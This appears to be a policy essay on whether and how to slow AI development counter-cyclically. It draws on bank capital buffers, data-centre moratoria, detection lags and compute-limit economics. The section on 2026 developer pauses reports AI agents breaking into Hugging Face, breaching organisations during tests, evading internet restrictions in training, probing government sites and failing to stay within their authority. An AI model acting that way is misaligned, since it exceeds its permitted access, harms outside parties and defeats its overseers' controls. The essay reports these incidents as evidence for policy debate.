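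Several states have also paused data centre projects. In July New York's governor halted new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials write rules, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that the governor of Texas paused about 1,800 projects until the state had audited their effects.

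On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these limits apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time such as 180 days, so Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the result when it describes all 40 as bans or halts to planned projects.

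This opposition looks a little like a counter-cyclical brake that nobody designed. Miquel Vila, who wrote the Data Center Watch report that WIRED covered, acknowledges that more construction may simply lead more communities to react. That makes changes in public opinion harder to measure, but it is how such a brake should behave, and it requires no index or authority.

But the resistance has not followed the boom closely. The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half in the second quarter of 2026, while the big technology companies were raising their spending plans. Voters also respond mostly to electricity bills, water and noise, so they would react the same way to a data centre that streamed films and would not react to a dangerous model running in an existing building.

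It is even less clear that the restrictions would loosen in a slump. The temporary ones expire on a set date, whatever the state of the industry, and officials can extend them. Baltimore County has extended its moratorium through 2027, according to CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports. Lawsuits can end a ban sooner, as in Hill County, Texas, which rescinded one after a developer sued.

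If companies stopped building, these rules would restrain nobody, just as a fixed cap does nothing in a slump. But they would still apply when construction resumed, so each boom could leave more restrictions in place than the last. Data Center Watch describes the surge in early 2026 as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike".

### Tightening the rules after a crash

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants to prepare reforms that Congress could pass after an AI crash. This is nearly the reverse of a counter-cyclical brake, because the rules would tighten in a slump.

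He explains why in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. Politicians in a crisis have no time to invent large reforms, so they use whatever is available. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a consumer protection agency partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a professor, had already proposed one. Much of the discussion of other ideas, such as postal banking, came about five years too late.

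Ramzanali thinks a crash is plausible because investment far exceeds revenue. He cites a forecast of $5 trillion of investment by 2030, compared with tens of billions in AI revenue. The revenue figure is already out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even at that pace, though, they would earn only a small part of what the industry is spending.

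Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* lists his proposals. Congress would stop chipmakers and cloud companies from investing in their own customers, and require data-centre owners to disclose who finances them. It would separate companies that make AI models from those that own data centres, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A new agency would regulate the largest AI and cloud companies like utilities. The government could also buy data centres from bankrupt owners and offer them to researchers as a public cloud.

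Most of these reforms would not directly slow AI. The public cloud would even use chips that might otherwise stand idle. Separating models from data centres could make it harder for developers to finance huge training runs, but Ramzanali aims to prevent companies from overinvesting and dominating the market.

Leicht expects politicians to lose interest in AI safety when progress slows, while Ramzanali expects a crash to make them act. Both could be right, because many voters would lose savings or jobs in a crash but wouldn't be hurt by a plateau. The best time to pass a law restraining AI booms may therefore be just after one has ended, even if the law wouldn't take effect until the next boom. Imposing new burdens immediately would risk deepening the slump.

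### The case for no brake

Opponents of any brake start with the benefits people would lose. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that more advanced AI could speed up economic growth and help find cures for diseases. A delay could therefore mean that some people die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time. The libertarian magazine Reason adds in *AI Relies on Data Centers* that most Americans with retirement savings own shares in the companies that a moratorium would harm. It also objects that a national ban takes away each community's right to decide for itself, although the 2026 ballots suggest that many communities would choose something close to a ban anyway.

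The evidence that AI progress is accelerating is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank also finds the dangers of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate. Fully automated research may only keep progress going at its present rate.

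The lack of clear acceleration is a good objection to claims that runaway progress has already begun, but a weaker one to limits in general. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and a month later Epoch AI's measurements showed nothing unusual in the pace of progress. A rule that tightened only when progress exceeded its trend might have done nothing about those models. The objection therefore weakens the case for a counter-cyclical brake more than the case for a fixed limit.

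Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, supports "building the brakes", by which he means giving society the ability to slow down. He also takes several objections seriously. International limits tend to concentrate power over AI in a few hands, a badly run slowdown could turn the public against safety measures, and an overhang could harm a society that hadn't adapted to it. He accepts that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefit of slowing down, even while AI still poses a serious risk.

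### Would China win?

Politicians' most common objection is that American limits would give China the lead. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the moratorium might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Democratic Senator John Fetterman called such a moratorium "China First". The bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, including China, but China also makes its own chips.

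AI Futures Project replies that the United States has time to spare. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. The second figure is larger because a halt would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. They train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered.

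These are the group's own estimates, and they imply that Chinese progress would slow to between a third and two thirds of its present speed. If Chinese developers turned out to need no help, they would catch up in four to eight months instead.

A partial slowdown would use up the lead more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months, progress is otherwise steady, and American companies drop to half speed. China would catch up in a year if it continued at full speed, or in two years if it dropped to three quarters of its speed. AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, so the slowdown would depend on the size of the lead as well as on conditions at home.

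Its other argument is that American developers can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined government, so if they race ahead, China may get the same capabilities soon afterwards. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could even have a larger lead when it matters most. This is plausible, but it depends on companies doing that work.

Carlsmith questions whether China would race regardless. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to race, you have a reason to race too. If it isn't, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may be far more than winning is worth. Each side might then hold back as long as it believes the other will. The percentages are invented, and the reasoning fails if one government doesn't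 believe in the danger. But the example shows that a race isn't inevitable just because both countries would like to win.

### Preparing first and deciding later

The Institute for Progress takes a middle position. It doesn't think the evidence justifies slowing down now, but it fears that an unprepared government would react badly if something went wrong. Its example is a ban on data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with dangerous research. The local votes suggest that this fear is realistic.

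It would choose policies for now by five criteria. They should

- deal only with serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI;
- be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small;
- not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create an agency that a government is likely to misuse.

Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. It also proposes stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against distillation and theft to extend the American lead, which would leave more time for a slowdown if one became necessary.

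Nearly every design for limiting AI requires a way to check how companies use their chips. Without one, officials could not enforce a cap on training, whether fixed or counter-cyclical.

Waiting is risky because the decision to slow down might come too late. AI Futures Project wants aggressive limits to begin around when AI can replace a company's software engineers, and it warns that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees this has happened. Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but they agree on trying moderate limits immediately, so that officials and companies learn how to run them before they need stricter ones.

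## Whether a surge can be detected in time and acted on

Unlike a fixed cap, a counter-cyclical limit works only if officials notice a surge, decide that it is real and tighten the limit before the surge ends. Bank supervisors have been trying to do this with credit booms for more than a decade, and their record is the closest available evidence.

### How supervisors calculate the bank buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives supervisors a three-step formula that starts by dividing a country's private credit by its GDP. Credit includes bonds and loans from lenders other than banks, so a boom still shows up if borrowers switch to another kind of lender.

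Second, they subtract the long-term trend in that ratio. They find the trend with a statistical method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which draws a smooth line through the data by minimising

Σ(*c* − μ)² + λ × Σ(change in the slope of μ)²

*c* is the actual ratio in each quarter and μ is the trend. The first part keeps the trend close to the data, and the second limits how much it bends. The committee sets λ at 400,000, which makes the trend bend very slowly. Supervisors calculate the trend for each date using only the data available at that date.

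Third, they turn the gap, in percentage points, into a buffer:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is zero if the gap is below 2 and stays at 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets if the gap is above 10. A gap of 6 gives 1.25%. Risky loans count for more than safe ones in risk-weighted assets.

Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. The committee tells supervisors not to follow the formula mechanically. For example, the gap can rise just because GDP is falling, and a recession is the wrong time to demand more capital.

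The buffer's main aim is still to keep banks lending in a downturn, and the committee treats any slowing of the boom as a "positive side benefit". Most advocates of a brake on AI want it mainly to slow the boom, so the buffer could work well in banking and still be a poor model for AI.

### How often the signal is wrong

The end of a trend line is the hardest part to estimate, because only later data can show whether a recent rise was a bubble or a lasting change. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) measured how much this matters in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. For each quarter from 1980 to 2010, they compared the US credit-to-GDP gap that supervisors could have calculated at the time with the gap calculated from the whole series.

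Early estimates of the gap between credit and its trend were typically off by 5.4 percentage points, almost as much as the typical gap. In 27% of quarters they had the wrong sign, showing credit above its trend when it was below, or the reverse. Revisions to the credit and GDP figures explained little of the error. Waiting a year hardly helped, since most of the error became apparent only after that.

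Edge and Meisenzahl then supposed that supervisors would act whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its values so far. This rule would have caught 91% of the quarters that still look extreme in hindsight, but only 40% of its alarms would have been correct. One false alarm came at the end of 2001, at the bottom of a recession. A buffer of 2 percentage points at that point could have cut lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion.

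A signal that is right 40% of the time may be good enough, depending on the benefit *B* of tightening limits in a real surge and the harm *C* of tightening them by mistake. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile when 0.4*B* is larger than 0.6*C*, that is, when *B* is more than one and a half times *C*. (This illustrative calculation borrows the bank signal's hit rate.) Someone who fears a catastrophe would easily accept those odds, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might not.

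*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap, arguing that it has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises, and that some critics misunderstand its purpose. That can be true even if the gap did poorly in one country over thirty years. But its defenders can test it against a long list of past banking crises, and nobody has a list like that for AI.

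Before choosing the gap, the Basel Committee compared it with other signals. Share and property prices helped identify a boom but fell long before banks were in trouble, so supervisors who followed them would have released the buffer too early. Bank losses were low in all good years, so they couldn't be used to tell a mild boom from an extreme one. A signal that helps in deciding when to tighten can therefore be useless for deciding when to loosen, which is probably true of AI as well.

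### What the buffers did in Spain and in 2020

Spain tried a similar device ten years before the Basel guidance. From 2000, Spanish banks had to put part of their profits in good years into a fund against future loan losses, even if no particular loan had gone bad. A formula set the amount, and the banks could draw on the fund when losses rose.

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2013), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply*, studied the results using records of nearly every business loan. The formula affected some banks more than others, so they could separate the rule's effect from a company's own troubles by comparing how much different banks lent to the same company.

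In the boom, the banks that had to set aside more money cut their lending more. But their customers mostly borrowed elsewhere, and after three quarters the credit available to companies had not discernibly fallen. If only some AI developers face a limit, investors and customers could likewise switch to developers that don't.

In the crisis that began in 2008, companies found it much harder to change banks. If a bank's fund was larger by 1% of its loans, credit to its business customers grew by 10 percentage points more and their employment by 2.7 points more. In the version that Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) published under the same title, the effects are 9 and 6 points. The employment estimate more than doubled, so its size is uncertain, but in both versions the fund helped. Spain's unemployment rate still passed 25%, so even a helpful buffer can be far too small.

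Countries first made wide use of the Basel buffer in a downturn in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic began. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, Britain from 1% to zero, Norway from 2.5% to 1% and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. The United States, Spain and Italy had kept theirs at zero through the preceding expansion, so they had nothing to release.

The release allowed banks to lend more. For example, a bank whose total capital requirement falls from 12% to 11% can support about 9% more lending with the same capital. It is hard to tell how much extra lending the release caused, because governments were guaranteeing business loans and central banks were offering cheap funding in the same weeks. The episode is better evidence that supervisors will loosen quickly in an obvious emergency. Several large countries had not tightened at all beforehand.

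### What the AI signals have shown since 2024

Someone running a counter-cyclical brake on AI could have followed several signals over the past three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index held up best. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose as follows (the yearly pace is calculated from the scores):

| Leading model | Date | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
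|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI, which uses many more models than this table, finds that progress sped up only once, by about 90% in April 2024, and has since stayed at roughly 14 or 15 points a year. The last column appears to show a steady acceleration, but the difference between 12 and 16 may come only from which models are in the table. A regulator who watched a few famous releases could easily have concluded, wrongly, that progress surged in 2026.

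Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 change used data up to December 2025, twenty months later. Others may well have suspected the change sooner, but it takes time to distinguish a faster trend from a few good models.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, or about 17-fold growth in a year, but only about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or less than fourfold growth in a year. Whether progress in early 2026 counts as a surge therefore depends on the baseline, since it was very fast compared with the longer trend but ordinary compared with the shorter one.

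In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the faster pace. By May it could hardly measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and says that its current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. So this signal stopped working just before the summer when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

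Investment could still be tracked. The four big spenders invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. But spending on a data centre comes well before the models it makes possible, and it also rises when chips get more expensive. A rule based on investment would have tightened limits throughout both years without identifying any particular danger.

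Revenue grew even faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In September 2026, reports of OpenAI's revenue conflicted, so its size could no longer be determined.

### A surge that officials notice four months late

Even a perfect index would react slowly, because a growth rate needs two measurements some time apart. Suppose that AI normally gains 15 index points a year and that this suddenly doubles to 30. Officials look at the gain over the past six months, convert it to a yearly rate and tighten the brake when the rate reaches 25. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.)

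After *t* months of faster progress, the six-month window contains 6 − *t* months at the old pace of 1.25 points a month and *t* months at the new pace of 2.5. The yearly rate is

2 × (1.25 × (6 − *t*) + 2.5 × *t*) = 15 + 2.5*t*

It reaches 25 after four months. By then the index has gained 10 points instead of 5.

There would be further delays. If developers used new models internally for three months before anyone outside could test them, a public index would reach the trigger only after seven months, when the best internal models would have gained 17.5 points. If officials had prompt access to internal models but gave companies a year's notice, as bank supervisors are allowed to, the limit would take effect after sixteen months. By then the best internal models would have gained 40 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

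A three-month window would halve the first delay, from four months to two, but it would also produce more false alarms because the index moves in jumps. Suppose the usual 15 points arrive as three releases of 5 points, four months apart, but one gains 7 instead. The six-month rate peaks at 24, just below the trigger. The three-month rate reaches 28 and sets off the trigger, even though the release was only 2 points larger than usual.

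Mehta's danger thresholds, which can trigger tighter rules at once, would avoid some of this delay. They could also catch a surge in one field, such as hacking, that might barely move an index combining tests of many abilities. Guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, describe a sectoral buffer for banks that applies only to one type of lending, such as home loans. An AI authority could similarly tighten the rules only for agents with network access.

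### A trend that catches up with the boom

The opposite problem appears once the brake is on. Suppose officials compare the latest pace with the average of the past three years, and growth stays at 30 points a year. The average gradually catches up:

| Time since growth doubled | Latest pace | Three-year average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 years | 30 | 25 | 5 |
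| 3 years | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the brake loosens as the gap closes, it is off after three years, although AI is still progressing twice as fast as before. (For simplicity, the example assumes that the brake doesn't slow growth.) The Hodrick-Prescott filter has the same weakness, though with such a stiff trend line the gap takes longer to close. This is partly intended for banks, because countries tend to accumulate more credit as their financial systems develop, but for AI it would mean treating any speed as safe once it had lasted long enough to become the trend.

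METR's time horizons suggest that this could happen quickly, since two years were enough to make the faster pace look ordinary.

Officials could instead compare growth with a fixed pace, such as 15 points a year. Limits would then stay tight for as long as progress was faster than that. If 30 points a year became the norm, the limits would never loosen. Someone would also have to decide how fast society can safely adapt, which can't be worked out from past index values.

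### What made developers pause in 2026

Several developers stopped some of their own work in the second half of 2026. These pauses give some idea of what makes people act.

The first pauses in training followed break-ins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

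Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

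OpenAI paused model training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that evaded its internet restrictions during training on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

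| Pause | What set it off | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed breaches during its own tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that evaded its restrictions, or earlier probing of government sites | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
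| Anthropic, next training run | Unfinished work on security and alignment | At least six weeks |

None of these companies stopped because progress had become too fast. The closest case to a capability trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its own safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI was responding to one model's capability rather than the pace of progress across the field.

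The pauses show that companies will stop some of their most valuable work during a record boom, at least when something has visibly gone wrong. But the pauses were short and narrow, and each company chose when to resume. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. The public accounts of the pauses come from companies with reputations to repair, so the companies may have given up less than it seems.

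This pattern is a reason to add incidents to the signals. A regulator allowed to tighten the rules after, say, two serious escapes in a quarter would have had grounds to act in July. But companies report many incidents themselves, and they would have a new reason to hide them. Hugging Face could disclose the July attack because it was the victim. If an agent only evades its restrictions during training, there may be no outside victim to report it.

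### Rules or judgement

An automatic rule saves time, which matters if the signal is already four months late. It also spares officials from defending an unpopular decision. Spain's formula filled the banks' funds before the crisis, while many countries that left the buffer to officials' discretion entered 2020 without one.

The main danger of automatic rules is that they keep following a signal after it has gone wrong. Edge and Meisenzahl's false alarm would have tightened credit in a recession. A limit tied in January 2026 to METR's time horizons would have had no reliable input by May. Even Spain didn't rely entirely on its formula. At the end of 2008 its authorities cut the minimum that banks had to keep in the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses they could expect on their loans, so that banks could use more of the fund.

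Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, find that European authorities use their discretion in ways that follow neither the Basel formula nor the indicators recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's body for financial stability. The authorities may have had better information than the formula uses, or they may have given in to pressure. Either way, publishing a reference signal hasn't made officials follow it. This is a problem for Mehta's index, which is supposed to work by making officials explain themselves.

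In a stronger version, the limit would tighten automatically two weeks after the signal crossed the trigger. The authority could stop this before then, for example if the signal was a false alarm, but only by publishing its reasons. felipecalerof's preset schedule with an override works in roughly this way.

The timing rules for banks also look wrong for AI. Bank supervisors tighten slowly because banks need months to raise capital, and loosen at once because a credit shortage does immediate harm. An AI developer can stop a training run within a day, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once copies have spread. Limits on AI should therefore tighten quickly and loosen slowly, at least where the danger comes from a new model. Short notice would also leave companies less time to rush work through before a tighter limit takes effect.

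### Why officials might not tighten, or not loosen

A boom is the hardest time to restrain an industry, because companies have the most money for lobbying and investors are making gains. The losses from tightening limits on a false alarm are also more visible than a disaster that the limits prevented.

Mehta expects large developers to lobby, hire former regulators and influence the wording of rules. He would require officials to wait before joining a developer and to disclose their private meetings with companies, and he would give the regulator its own machine-learning experts. The experts are probably the most important measure in a surge, because companies know much more about their newest models than officials do.

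Politics can also weaken the limits before a boom arrives. Mehta notes that the American government turned its AI safety institute into a centre for standards and innovation in 2025. Even the established system for naming financial companies whose failure could endanger the economy got stricter rules in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would reverse some of them.

Officials may be just as reluctant to loosen a limit as to tighten it. People will blame them if they loosen it and a catastrophe follows, but few will notice if keeping it delays a useful discovery by a year. Bank supervisors have an obvious reason to loosen in a crisis, when companies can't get loans. An AI slump might bring no such emergency, especially if developers had cut back so far that the limit no longer restrained them. Officials could then leave the limit in place almost by accident, and find that loosening it had become more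 controversial once growth resumed.

The Basel Committee advises supervisors to announce how long they expect a release to last, so that banks are willing to use the capital. This advice might backfire for AI. If developers knew that a limit would be loose for a year, they would have a strong incentive to fit as much training as possible into that year.

### A power that a government could abuse

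A body that can slow every leading developer could use that power for other purposes. Mehta's examples are spying on companies' capabilities under the pretext of safety, forcing companies to help the intelligence services, demanding secret access to their systems, and punishing those that fall out of political favour. A hostile government could also inherit, unchanged, a voluntary reporting system built under a well-meaning one.

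felipecalerof compares building the authority to slow AI with "handing the government a hammer" that it will use even when another tool would be better. This is an argument for waiting until a brake is clearly necessary. Against it, he points out that a mild brake introduced early may be easier to accept and to tighten later. The detection lag supports the second view, because a government that starts to build its authority after it notices a surge will almost certainly be too late.

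The design can limit the abuse somewhat. AI Futures Project argues that corruption is easier to catch when the rule is a compute share, because a company either exceeded it or didn't. But officials could still favour a company by choosing which tests go into the index or which companies the limit covers. It would help if one body calculated the index and another set the limit, so that no single body could both produce a surge in the index and punish companies for it.

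Mehta proposes several further protections:

- The law would restrict what officials may do with companies' reports, with penalties for other uses.
- Companies would report evidence about capabilities and security, but not the models themselves or their users' data.
- Developers and civil society would have seats on an oversight board.
- Companies could challenge their designation in court.
- The whole system would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

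Court challenges could delay tighter limits for longer than a surge lasts, so the limits would need to stay in force while judges heard the cases. The law's expiry date is a harder problem. If it fell in the middle of a boom, Congress would have to renew the law under the same pressure the law was meant to withstand. The law could provide for an automatic one-year extension whenever the limits were tight, but then a government that wanted to keep the power would have a reason to keep them tight.

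## How much a compute limit slows capability growth

Even if officials tighten a compute limit in time, it may slow AI progress less than they expect, because models also improve through better algorithms. The effect of a limit depends mostly on whether developers could keep finding better ones with less compute.

### From chips to capability and back

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. It also lets researchers run more experiments, which is how they find most of their better algorithms. The resulting model in turn brings in revenue and investment that pay for more compute, and it helps with the research.

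Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw these links as a graph. They give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Suppose a 1% better model raises revenue by 0.5%, 1% more revenue brings 1% more compute, and 1% more compute makes the next model 0.4% better. The loop then returns 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2% for each 1% put in. (These numbers are illustrative.)

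Each type of brake acts mainly on one link:

| Link | Brake | When it slows models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to larger training runs | Cap on single training runs | From the next model |
| Compute to experiments and algorithms | Cap, tax or maximum share for research compute | Over several years |
| Better models to faster research | Delay before a new model may do AI research | More as AI does more of the research |
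| Sales to investment and more compute | Tax on deployment | Slowly and uncertainly |
| Construction to total compute | Data-centre moratorium | Once existing sites are full |

The effect of sales on compute is hard to predict because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, outside investors fund most of AI developers' spending. A deployment tax would therefore slow training mainly by lowering investors' expectations of future sales.

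The first two links overlap, because a cap on training runs can also slow the discovery of algorithms. felipecalerof points out that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers, wouldn't have worked at GPT-2's size, however many experiments OpenAI had run.

### What halving the growth of compute would do

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit six times as effective. Effective compute then grows thirtyfold. Since growth multiplies, it is easier to add up logarithms:

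ln 5 + ln 6 = 1.61 + 1.79 = 3.40

A limit that halves the logarithmic growth of compute cuts it from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving as before, progress continues at

(0.80 + 1.79) / 3.40 ≈ 76% of its former speed.

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, both terms halve and so does the speed. Three years' worth of progress would take 3.9 years in the first case and 6 years in the second. If half of algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, the speed would be 63% of its original value.

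These growth rates are illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold, and the next lowest is 2.5-fold. If compute still grows fivefold, varying algorithmic progress from 2.5-fold to tenfold only moves the 76% figure to between 68% and 79%. The result is much more sensitive to how much algorithms depend on compute.

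The estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year may be somewhat high. Cunningham and colleagues find that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. If compute and algorithms together grow thirtyfold a year, the index would rise 22 points a year, but Epoch AI measures 14 or 15. Threefold algorithmic improvement would give about 18, which is closer.

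### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer with less compute might make up for it by having more or better researchers choose its experiments carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A larger resulting increase in compute per employee would indicate that compute and researchers can replace each other more easily.

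The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu's first model gives an estimate of 2.58. Their second model counts the experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, because those experiments take more compute as the models grow. It gives an estimate of −0.10. In theory the value can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

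These results have opposite implications for a limit. Suppose the government halves research compute just as AI agents multiply research labour by ten. With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weights on the two inputs, research effort roughly quadruples. With an elasticity of zero, it halves. (This is an illustrative calculation with Whitfill and Wu's type of formula.)

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, dropping from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above 1 to below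 it.

AI systems that do research also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If a cap counts this use as research, as felipecalerof's principle implies, a company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments. Substitution would then help it less than Whitfill and Wu's first model suggests.

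### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known algorithmic improvements. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they tested, combined, raised efficiency only 7.9-fold in their small models.

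They attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The first is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformers that nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The second change was to train models on more data relative to their size, which multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

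A cap at today's largest size would preserve these past gains but might prevent similar ones in the future. Such gains would also be harder to find, because a method that works very well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 6 to 10 lifts capability from 60 to 100. Raising it further does nothing until *T* grows as well. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop too, even with a stream of new ideas.

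Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. They also didn't test newer methods such as reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found that algorithms whose advantage grows with scale contributed almost nothing. But it used historical data, in which algorithms and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

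Cunningham and colleagues raise a stronger objection. Companies may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. Under a lasting limit, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well on the compute they had. A limit might slow algorithmic progress sharply at first, but less once researchers adapted.

### Slower compute growth and longer tasks

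Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come down on the side of 50%. Their model describes algorithmic progress as

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the compute spent on experiments. The parameter λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithms, and the time horizon (the length of the tasks a model can complete) grows half as fast.

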